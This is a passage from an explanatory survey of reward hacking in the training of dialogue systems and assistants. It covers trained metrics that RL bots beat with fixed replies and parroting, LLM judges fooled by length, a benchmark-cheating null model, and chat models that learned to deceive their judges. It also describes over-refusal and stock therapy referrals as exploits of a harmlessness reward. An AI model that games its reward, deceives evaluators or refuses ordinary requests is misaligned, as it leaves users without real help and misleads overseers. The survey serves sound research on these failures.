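ADEM, the neural network that predicts a human rating, compares a reply with the conversation so far and with a reference reply, then adds the two results. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) altered good replies from Twitter conversations and checked how the score changed. Removing the punctuation raised the score in 64 percent of cases, although it didn't make the replies better. It hardly bothered people, who gave a sample of the replies without punctuation 4.83 out of 5.

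The average score rose only from 2.75 to 2.85, because ADEM gives almost everything a score near 2.75. According to *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, training penalises wrong extreme predictions so heavily that the network learns to predict scores close to the average.

Replies that repeated the conversation back to the user averaged 3.03 on ADEM, higher than the real replies. The fixed reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real reply in 87 percent of cases. Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93 on ADEM, but people rated 250 of them at 1.9 on average.

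### Six metrics and three strategies

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, let reinforcement learning look for such weaknesses. They started from Blenderbot, an open-domain chatbot, and trained it to maximise one metric at a time. None of the six metrics needs a reference reply:

- USR Ret estimates relevance, using a model that learned to pick out the real next reply in a conversation.
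- USR MLM estimates fluency by hiding words in the reply and measuring how well a language model can guess them.
- USR Full combines USR Ret and USR MLM.
- ATT, an adversarial Turing test, estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the reply.
- MAUDE learned to tell real replies from false ones.
- BlenderLM is the score that Blenderbot's own language model gives the reply.

The conversations came from three datasets: DailyDialog (everyday situations), Empathetic Dialogues (emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (small talk in assigned characters). Deriu and colleagues ran each combination of metric and dataset ten times, for 180 runs of 7,500 updates each. They kept the highest-scoring run from each set of ten, so the results show the worst that training found rather than what a typical run would do. Their training formula contains no KL penalty.

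In all 18 combinations, the bot ended up with one of three degenerate strategies. The most common, in 13 of them, was a fixed response. Trained on MAUDE with DailyDialog, the bot answered everything with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" The second was the parrot, which copies the conversation with small changes. When someone complained about sharing three toilets with 25 people, one parrot replied that it had "always wanted to move 25 people and 3 toilets". The third was the pattern, a template that the bot fills with words from the conversation. When a user said that a presentation had gone well and that being prepared had given them confidence, the bot replied "i don't think i gained confidence by being so prepared" and said it was sorry to hear that.

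These metrics don't penalize the bot for repeating a fixed response because they score one reply at a time. "What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" is a sensible answer to bad news, and no metric in the experiment checks whether the bot said the same thing in the previous conversation.

These are the average scores on DailyDialog. The second column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies, and the last column gives the score for copying the conversation, which Deriu and colleagues tested separately.

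| Metric | Correlation | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | Strategy found by training | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.56 | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
| USR MLM | 0.14 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.811 |
| USR Full | 0.56 | 4.95 | 7.90 | 7.09 (pattern) | 9.43 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0002 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
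| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.233 |

The most extreme result was for ATT, on which a jumble of asterisks, exclamation marks and the word "freaking" scored about 700 times as high as human replies. This result is also the least informative, because ATT was a poor metric before anyone trained on it. It classified nearly every human reply in DailyDialog as machine-written, and its scores on PersonaChat correlated slightly negatively with human ratings. USR Ret is a fairer test because it correlated with human ratings about as well as any metric in the study. Training still raised its score almost to the maximum of 1 with copied text.

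Deriu and colleagues did not check these numbers by asking people to rate the trained bots, because they considered the bots' low quality obvious. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the published scores for human replies are also identical to those of a retrieval bot on five of the six metrics. The bot may usually have picked the human reply from its list of candidates, or someone may have copied a row by mistake.

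### A combined metric that rewards copying

Of the six metrics, USR Full is the most similar to the 2019 hybrid score, and it was the only one on which human replies scored higher than the trained strategy on DailyDialog. Deriu and colleagues remark that it seems more resistant to the strategies that training found. But they calculated those scores by extracting each strategy and applying it by hand, and their appendix shows that the trained bots themselves scored higher.

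| Dataset | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | Extracted strategy | Trained bot itself | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 4.95 | 7.90 | 7.09 | 7.65 | 9.43 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 7.65 | 7.61 | 7.24 | 8.67 | 9.62 |
| PersonaChat | 6.80 | 7.51 | 7.54 | 7.70 | 8.93 |

The combined metric scored human replies higher only on DailyDialog, by a quarter of a point. On Empathetic Dialogues, it scored the trained bot more than a point above human replies. On PersonaChat, the paper reports that the parrot beat humans by a significant margin, but the extracted parrot's lead is 0.03 points and the trained bot's is 0.19.

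When trained on either component alone, the bot outscored human replies on all three datasets, which is some evidence that combining the components made the score harder to raise. The combination may also have prevented fixed responses. Training on USR MLM always produced one and training on USR Ret produced one on PersonaChat, but training on USR Full never did, probably because a reply that ignores the conversation scores too low on relevance. The bot trained on USR Full still learned to parrot or fill in a template, so limiting its score did not make it better at conversation.

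Plain copying beats human replies on USR Full by 1.4 to 2.0 points. The reason is visible in the formula, which one can recover from the published averages. They all fit this weighted sum to within about 0.01:

USR Full ≈ 6.15 × USR Ret + 2.72 × USR MLM + 1.09

On DailyDialog, copying raises USR Ret from 0.928 to 0.998, which adds 0.43 points, and USR MLM from 0.409 to 0.811, which adds 1.09, so the two components don't conflict on this exploit. Copied text is on topic, which presumably makes it look relevant. The words that the metric hides in the reply are also easy to guess, because they appear earlier in the conversation. Taking the minimum or the product of the two components would also give the copy a higher score. On PersonaChat, USR Ret is almost the same for the copy (0.925) and human replies (0.927), so nearly all of the copy's advantage comes from USR MLM.

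An opposing component would have to measure the overlap directly. The gap on Empathetic Dialogues suggests that it would need to lower the score of a full copy by at least two points more than that of an ordinary reply. The bot could then learn to produce copies that the overlap measure misses, perhaps by changing "you" to "I", as some of the parrots already did.

Deriu and colleagues attribute training's settling for 7.65 on DailyDialog, when copying would have earned 9.43, to a lack of exploration. Their bots' word choices quickly became very predictable, and a policy that always says much the same thing stops discovering alternatives. A later paper, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), suggests what determines which exploit a model adopts first. It describes training a small language model on mathematics problems with other language models as markers, after teaching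 it to give 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates. For each kind, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the marker accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only 6 of those runs.

Blenderbot probably almost never repeats a whole conversation word for word, so plain copying would rarely have earned a reward early in training, however highly USR Full scored it. The result on DailyDialog would then partly reflect Blenderbot's habits. It also might not hold later in training. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second kind of worthless answer took hold later, and each time the marker accepted it more often than the first.

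Deriu and colleagues knew of no remedy. In a workshop report from the same year, Mehri and colleagues, including Deriu, call the problem under-researched and ask for metrics designed to withstand such attacks. They also recommend combining metrics for separate qualities, because combinations tend to correlate better with human ratings. But a combined metric can correlate better without withstanding attacks. In the experiment by Deriu and colleagues, combining metrics barely improved even the correlation. USR Full correlated better than USR Ret on one dataset, worse on another and equally well on the third.

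### Length control for language-model judges

Developers now commonly use a large language model to judge replies. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model and produces a win rate. The judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 22.9 percent, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 percent.

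Their correction works like an opposing criterion that takes back whatever an answer gained through length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model + length + instruction

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off for large differences. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The corrected win rate is calculated with the length term set to zero. Suppose the terms for a long-winded answer add up to 0.4, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance of winning, and 0.5 of that comes from length. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1 and the chance drops to about 48 percent.

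The correction narrowed the gap in scores between concise and detailed answers, to 41.9 percent for concise and 51.6 percent for detailed. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, that improvement falls just short of statistical significance.

The correction also created a new exploit. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length and discounts them. Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, and the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent. They then discouraged large weights on length in the regression, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

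Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, exposed a far worse failure with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. Texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons, but one designed to confuse the judge won 76.9 percent on AlpacaEval. The text was short, so length control, the opposing criterion, raised its score to 86.5 percent. The best genuine model whose result had been verified at the time scored 57.5 percent with length control. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues built this text deliberately, so the result shows how far the scores can depart from quality, but not that ordinary training would produce such a gap.

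### Length control during training

Length and quality can also conflict within a training reward, and the rule for combining them then matters a lot. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score quality. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

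Suppose an answer scores 0.62 for quality in a group that averages 0.60, but is too long to receive a bonus for short answers that averages 0.05 across the group. Its total reward is then 0.03 below the group average, so training discourages it despite its above-average quality. Weng and colleagues tested one existing method that builds length into the reward and found that the direction of training was reversed in this way for 11.7 percent of answers.

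One alternative to building length into the reward is to use a gate. Training selects which answers to encourage based on quality alone, then encourages the shorter ones among them more strongly. All the methods compared made answers about 30 percent shorter than training on quality alone did. The gate kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement in benchmark scores, while two methods that built length into the reward kept 68 to 76 percent.

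The gate protects only what the reward model measures. Training the larger model on quality alone raised its benchmark scores for difficult requests and creative writing but lowered its score for following precise instructions from 53.0 to 40.1. With the gate, that score was 39.0. GPT-4.1 judged the benchmarks that improved, so these gains too could partly reflect a judge's preferences.

### Training against newer judges

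Length appears to influence recent judges much less. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, and found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every one. Some judges still favoured an answer for its position. The most biased chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though it saw each pair in both orders. In separate tests, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges reduce both biases but do not remove them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reward-model training on open-ended requests led to longer answers, but correcting for length and formatting lowered these models' win rates by less than 3 points.

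All of this concerns answers from models that had not been trained against the judge. On reasoning problems, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found weaknesses that persisted even when judges used extra computation while judging.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) show how little a static test can reveal about how a judge will perform in training. They trained several judges to imitate a much stronger model, then trained chat models against those judges. One judge with 14 billion parameters, which scored answers without reasoning first, agreed with the stronger model slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason. But chat models trained against the larger judge exploited it, while those trained against the reasoning judge scored very well with the stronger model. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from a KL penalty.

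The researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these chat models, and in all of them the model had deceived the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose this model's creative writing over that of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90 percent of comparisons. Another chat model, trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs, used similar tricks to beat the baselines more than 95 percent of the time. Controlling for style lowered its win rate only to 91 percent for creative writing and 86 percent for difficult requests.

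Liu and colleagues also tried something closer to a combined score by giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria written for each request. Its agreement with the stronger model rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but the chat models exploited it as before. The judge still gave one overall score, so the experiment didn't test criteria that were scored separately and could conflict.

Exploits learned against a weaker judge may at least work less well on a stronger one. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the needless questions and copied turns that had worked on a small judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could not afford to train against the larger model, so they don't know what exploits that would have encouraged.

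Another approach is to add opposing criteria as exploits appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a judge checks each reply against a list of penalties that grows during training. In simulated counselling conversations of up to four replies, the method reportedly worked as it had for single replies. The list came to include penalties for stacked questions and for framing questions as a choice of options. Each of these penalties opposes an exploit that the model has already found, whereas the two components of USR Full did not oppose copying.

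## Composite rewards on DailyDialog and the point of over-optimisation

A component can be useful early in training and harmful later. A fixed weighted sum gives it the same weight throughout, even after further gains on it have stopped improving the conversation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the value at which each component stops being useful, then adjusted the weights during training so that the policy would stop there. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

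The idea builds on the curve that Gao and colleagues had measured a year earlier, in which quality rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is again the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. Quality peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and is back where it began where ln d = α/β, about 2.7 times as far out. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

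But distance from the starting model is a poor guide to when training should stop, because methods move away from it at very different rates. Reinforcement learning moved much further than picking the best of many samples did, both before and after quality peaked. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also used scores to define their stopping points.

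### Two rewards and a separate evaluation

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, the collection of everyday conversations that Deriu and colleagues also used. The model reads up to five utterances and writes the next one. It earns two rewards, both of which compare its reply with what the person in the original conversation said next:

- METEOR, a metric from machine translation, measures overlap with the human reply, giving credit for synonyms and similar phrasing as well as identical words.
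- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies to the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

A third score, which the policy never trains on, stands in for quality. It gives equal weight to the average of three overlap metrics (two versions of BLEU and one of ROUGE, a similar metric) and the average of three measures of variety and length. Each metric is rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the range of values seen when the policy trained on one reward alone.

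This evaluation is itself a mixture of proxies, and BLEU is a weak one for conversation. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose the metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether a training method avoids over-optimisation when it does happen, but not how often it happens in dialogue.

### Proxy points

The group first trained GPT-2 on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five runs for each and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. A component's proxy point is its value when the evaluation score starts to fall.

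They then pooled the ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. It peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so the intent target was to match the human reply's intent 48 percent of the time.

An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree. Let x and y be the gains on two components since training began, and suppose that

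evaluation = constant − (x − 6)² − (y − 6)²

The best policy gains 6 on both x and y. A developer who trains on x alone sees only part of this surface, because y changes along with x. If y changes by k for every unit of x, evaluation peaks at x = 6(1 + k)/(1 + k²).

| Change in y when x rises by 1 (k) | Apparent proxy point for x |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6 |

When the components conflict, as in the first row, y falls as x rises, which cancels the benefit and makes evaluation peak early. The same happens when the developer trains on y alone. Thresholds of 2.4 for both would then stop training well short of the best policy, if some policy can reach 6 on both. When y rises half as fast as x, the separate proxy points are too high, so using both would overshoot the peak.

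Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between components has a significant effect on proxy points, but their evidence is a single pair of components, and they did not vary the correlation to see whether the points moved. The location of the joint peak is also uncertain, because the surface is a degree-10 polynomial with 66 coefficients and none of the ten runs reached the predicted peak. The better evidence is that training with the joint thresholds later gave a higher evaluation score than training with the separate ones.

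### Weights that change during training

To make the policy stop at the thresholds, the group used Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Each component has a multiplier that sets its weight. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes replies to a batch of conversations.
2. The program calculates each component's value and subtracts it from the threshold.
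3. If the value is below the threshold, the multiplier rises. If the value is above, the multiplier falls.
4. The policy trains on the components with their new weights.

In simplified form, the best version of the method maximises

(2 − w₁ − w₂) × closeness + w₁ × METEOR + w₂ × intent

where closeness is the negative of the KL distance from the starting model, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1 calculated from a multiplier. Suppose METEOR is at 0.18. That is below the threshold of 0.23, so w₁ keeps rising. If METEOR then reaches 0.25, w₁ starts to fall, and it can become negative, at which point the policy loses reward for overlap with the human reply. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, closeness has a weight of 0.9. Once both components are at their thresholds, the only way to improve is to move back towards the starting model.

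The weights change during training, unlike those in a fixed weighted sum. Excess METEOR adds no reward once its weight has fallen to zero, and if intent falls short, its weight keeps rising until the policy corrects the shortfall.

### Results

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five training rules, with five runs for each.

| Rule | What the policy maximises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Weighted sum of the components, with a KL penalty | Lower evaluation than the best two rules |
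| Exact thresholds | Closeness, with each component at its threshold | Best by a small margin at the end of training |
| Minimum thresholds | Closeness, with each component at or above its threshold | Almost as good, but intent rose past its threshold |
| Maximum thresholds | Weighted sum, with each component at or below its threshold | Kept to the limits, but training was unstable and evaluation lower |
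| Penalty for missing | Fixed penalties for the squared distance from each threshold | Lower evaluation than the best two rules |

The gains were modest. On the published charts, the best of ten fixed weightings reached about 0.66 on the evaluation scale, and the best constrained runs reached about 0.7. Thresholds 10 percent lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner. Thresholds 10 percent higher also gave worse results, because the policy ignored closeness and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful.

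Sample replies suggest that the scores capture little. In one conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and the doctor says that an examination is needed. In the dataset, the patient then tells the doctor to go ahead. The model with fixed weights instead generated "What's the matter? You're always so busy." The model with exact thresholds generated "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", which is more relevant but is the doctor's line. No metric in the evaluation measures whether a reply fits the person who is supposed to be speaking.

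The experiment also provides little evidence about conflict between criteria. Moskovitz and colleagues mention safety and helpfulness as rewards that may oppose each other, but METEOR and intent probably don't, since a reply that shares the human reply's words will often share its purpose. With minimum thresholds, the intent score kept rising after passing its threshold, perhaps because training on METEOR raised it too. The results don't isolate the effect of combining the rewards either, because the runs with fixed weights had a KL penalty and the single-reward runs did not.

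### The cost of finding thresholds

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs of 8 to 10 hours each on one Nvidia A100 chip. Tuning the fixed weights took the same number of runs, so the comparison was fair. Evaluation would be a larger burden for most developers. The researchers could calculate their evaluation scores automatically, but a developer who wanted the thresholds to reflect human opinion would have to collect new ratings many times during each run.

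Stopping training when the ratings start to fall is awkward with several components, because each may stop being useful at a different time and stopping halts them all at once. Fixed weights also suit only the length of training for which the developer chose them. When the group trained for three times as long, the rule with exact thresholds held up better than fixed weights, although one of the rule's three runs became unstable after about twice the usual length.

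Another version searches for thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, which looks for a maximum without using gradients. With two components, the method starts from three pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair and evaluates it there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats. The run takes twice as many steps as an ordinary one, about 20 hours, but needs no earlier runs. It matched or beat the other methods with a fraction of their total computation. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the policy could reach only a small range of thresholds, so the starting pairs may already have included a reasonable one. In one published example, the search settled on a local maximum and missed the highest one.

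Multipliers can also make training oscillate. By the time a multiplier has fallen far enough, the component may be well past its threshold, and the correction overshoots in the other direction. The usual theory guarantees that the average over training converges, but not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for training that sets a minimum for each of several preferences. A minimum keeps the policy from neglecting a component but not from exploiting one.

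Another way to limit a component is to give no credit beyond what is required. The reward in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, on format, length and novelty. A reply that passes all three earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, so the policy can't make up for failing one check by doing better on another. This needs no multipliers, but someone still has to set each pass mark. The reward also doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones if both pass.

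### When a fixed score hides falling quality

Holding a proxy score at a threshold does not fix quality, because policies with the same score can differ in quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using one learned reward model at a time as the proxy and a larger reward model in place of human judges. They ran several trials to estimate the proxy score at which over-optimisation begins, then trained with the most cautious estimate as an exact threshold. The smaller reward model's score stayed near the threshold, but the larger one's kept changing. They concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins.

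This experiment tested the method on a larger model and a learned reward, a setup closer to how developers train assistants. It only partly repeated the earlier experiment. It used a single reward, so there was no joint proxy point to find, and the group changed how the multiplier worked because their runs had fewer steps.

Dai and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They separated replies containing any token that was practically impossible under a model of that data from those without one. The smaller reward model agreed with the larger one on 75.9 percent of comparisons for replies without such tokens. For replies with them, agreement was 58.1 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and these replies became more common as training went on. Their method gives such tokens the lowest possible value and doesn't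 change the values of other tokens. In their tests of this method, the larger model's score kept rising for all three sizes of reward model.

A developer could also watch for warning signs during training instead of fixing a threshold beforehand. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators for halting training before quality collapses. The number of impossible tokens might serve as one, since it rose sharply alongside over-optimisation in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

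### Ensembles of similar reward models

Developers also combine reward models that are meant to measure the same thing into a group called an ensemble. The models aren't designed to conflict, but developers hope they will make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

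Suppose four of the models score an exploit at 3 and the fifth scores it at −2, while all five score an ordinary reply at 1. The exploit's average score is 2, so training on the average rewards it more than the ordinary reply. Its minimum score is −2. The variance of its scores is 4, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the third rule gives it 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The ordinary reply gets 1 under both cautious rules, so it scores higher than the exploit under each.

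Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They reversed a quarter of the judgements in some of the training data to imitate disagreement between people. When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean data and 70 to 75 percent with noisy data. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in these tests, but averaging did when the data were noisy.

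Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble's cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, at 0.2, and this lowered the final quality considerably.

Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. If all five models score the exploit at 3, every rule gives it 3. The same limit applies when errors are only partly shared. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

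ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With five models and independent errors, this is 0.2. At a correlation of 0.6 it is 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Models that share their training data and differ only in random seed are likely to share many errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues made this point about reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), concluding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Dai and colleagues, who cite that work, tested ensembles of four reward models with the minimum and variance rules and still saw over-optimisation. They suggest that all four models overrated the same unfamiliar replies. Coste and colleagues used much smaller models, which may partly explain their better results.

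Conflicting components could catch some of these shared errors, because a measure of repetition doesn't depend on what a reward model learned about helpfulness. But the cautious rules for ensembles are harder to apply to such components. Disagreement in an ensemble means that at least one model is wrong, whereas a question score and a similarity score normally disagree even for good replies. A penalty on variance would therefore discourage many good replies.

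*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the cautious approach from the worst of five trained reward models to the worst of all possible rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. This covers errors that no ensemble of similar models would reveal. However, according to the paper's appendix, the correlation does not limit the reward for actions the reference policy never takes. For a chatbot, these would include strange replies that appear only after training has begun.

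## Helpfulness and harmlessness as opposing rewards in assistants

Developers commonly train large language model assistants to be both helpful and harmless, two criteria that conflict far more obviously than questions and similarity do. An assistant can earn a top score for harmlessness by refusing every request, which is a degenerate strategy much like copying the user. It can earn a high score for helpfulness by complying with every request, including one for a scam email, which gives the user what they asked for but harms other people. If the reward includes both criteria, an assistant that uses either strategy should lose about as much on one criterion as it gains on the other.

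### Two sets of human preferences

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful one. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

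The group then trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly on helpfulness. If the criteria had been merely unrelated, both models would have scored about 50 percent. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both criteria, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent for the smallest model but by only 1.5 percent for the largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

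The mixed reward model then supplied the reward for training assistants:

reward = score from the mixed reward model − 0.001 × KL distance

The KL distance was typically below 100, so the KL penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unnecessary. Because the penalty had so little effect, their experiment is a better test of combined criteria than most. Assistants trained on both criteria were still very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone, which were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

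### Over-refusal as exploitation

Earlier in the project, however, many of the assistants trained on both criteria gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues scored one such assistant on each kind of prompt separately, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

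Telling a mildly annoyed user to see a therapist raises the harmlessness score without making anyone safer, so it exploits the score even though the reply looks responsible. This behaviour is also easy to learn, because a model needs only to recognise a sensitive message and produce a stock reply, whereas being helpful takes a different skill for almost every question.

The group's data collection made the problem worse. Crowdworkers who were red-teaming always continued with the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the data had no examples of a very good answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues also suggest that a mixed reward model may in effect classify a message by the dataset it resembles and then apply that dataset's standard. If so, replies to a sad message that looks like red-teaming are scored mainly for harmlessness, and an unhelpful reply loses little reward. The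 criteria then hardly conflict on an individual reply, as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. A model could then learn to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

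Over-refusal became a common complaint in 2023. Lambert describes a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. The assistant declined to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". He cautions against blaming reinforcement learning alone, because system prompts and the developers' choice of training data also affect how often a model refuses.

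### Four ways to combine the scores

Later developers mostly kept the two criteria in separate models and combined the scores by formula. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta switched between a safety model and a helpfulness model, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead set a limit on harm. A cost model gives harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, and training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost under the limit. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the policy trains on

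reward = helpfulness − λ × (cost − limit)

where λ is a multiplier of the kind Moskovitz and colleagues used, and rises while the average cost is over the limit.

OpenAI multiplies the scores in the method it calls safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) set out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can earn the helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

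Suppose that a user makes a request that is risky to answer in full, and that three possible replies have these invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 |
| General information without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Full, unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For Safe RLHF, the cost here is 0.5 minus the safety score, and the limit is 0. A mixed reward model has no formula to apply, so the three numbers in its row are also invented. The refusal scores higher than the general information because a red-teaming crowdworker would usually have picked the general information as more harmful.

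| Rule | Bare refusal | General information | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward model | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Llama 2, prompt tagged as risky | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, prompt not tagged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Safe RLHF, λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Safe RLHF, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe RLHF, λ = 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −1.1 |
| Safe-completion training | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The refusal scores higher than the unsafe answer in every row except Safe RLHF with a λ of 0.5. The rules differ more in how they score the general information, which is the reply a developer would presumably want. A mixed reward model trained on data like Anthropic's may score the bare refusal higher. Llama 2's rule also scores the refusal higher when the prompt is tagged, because it then uses only the safety score. Meta reduced this effect by including 10 percent helpfulness data when training its safety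 model, which made the model more accurate at comparing two safe replies.

When a prompt isn't tagged, Llama 2's rule depends on the threshold. On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the replies that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 percent of all unsafe replies. If the safety model had given the unsafe answer 0.2 instead of 0.1, the rule would have switched to the helpfulness score and given the answer a reward of 0.9, the highest value in its row.

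Multiplication avoids such a jump, but it rules out unsafe answers only if their safety score is exactly 0. With a safety score of 0.3, the full answer would get a reward of 0.27, which is higher than the refusal's but lower than the general information's. Multiplication therefore protects best against unsafe answers when the policy can find a reply that is both safe and useful.

### Fixed weights against a moving multiplier

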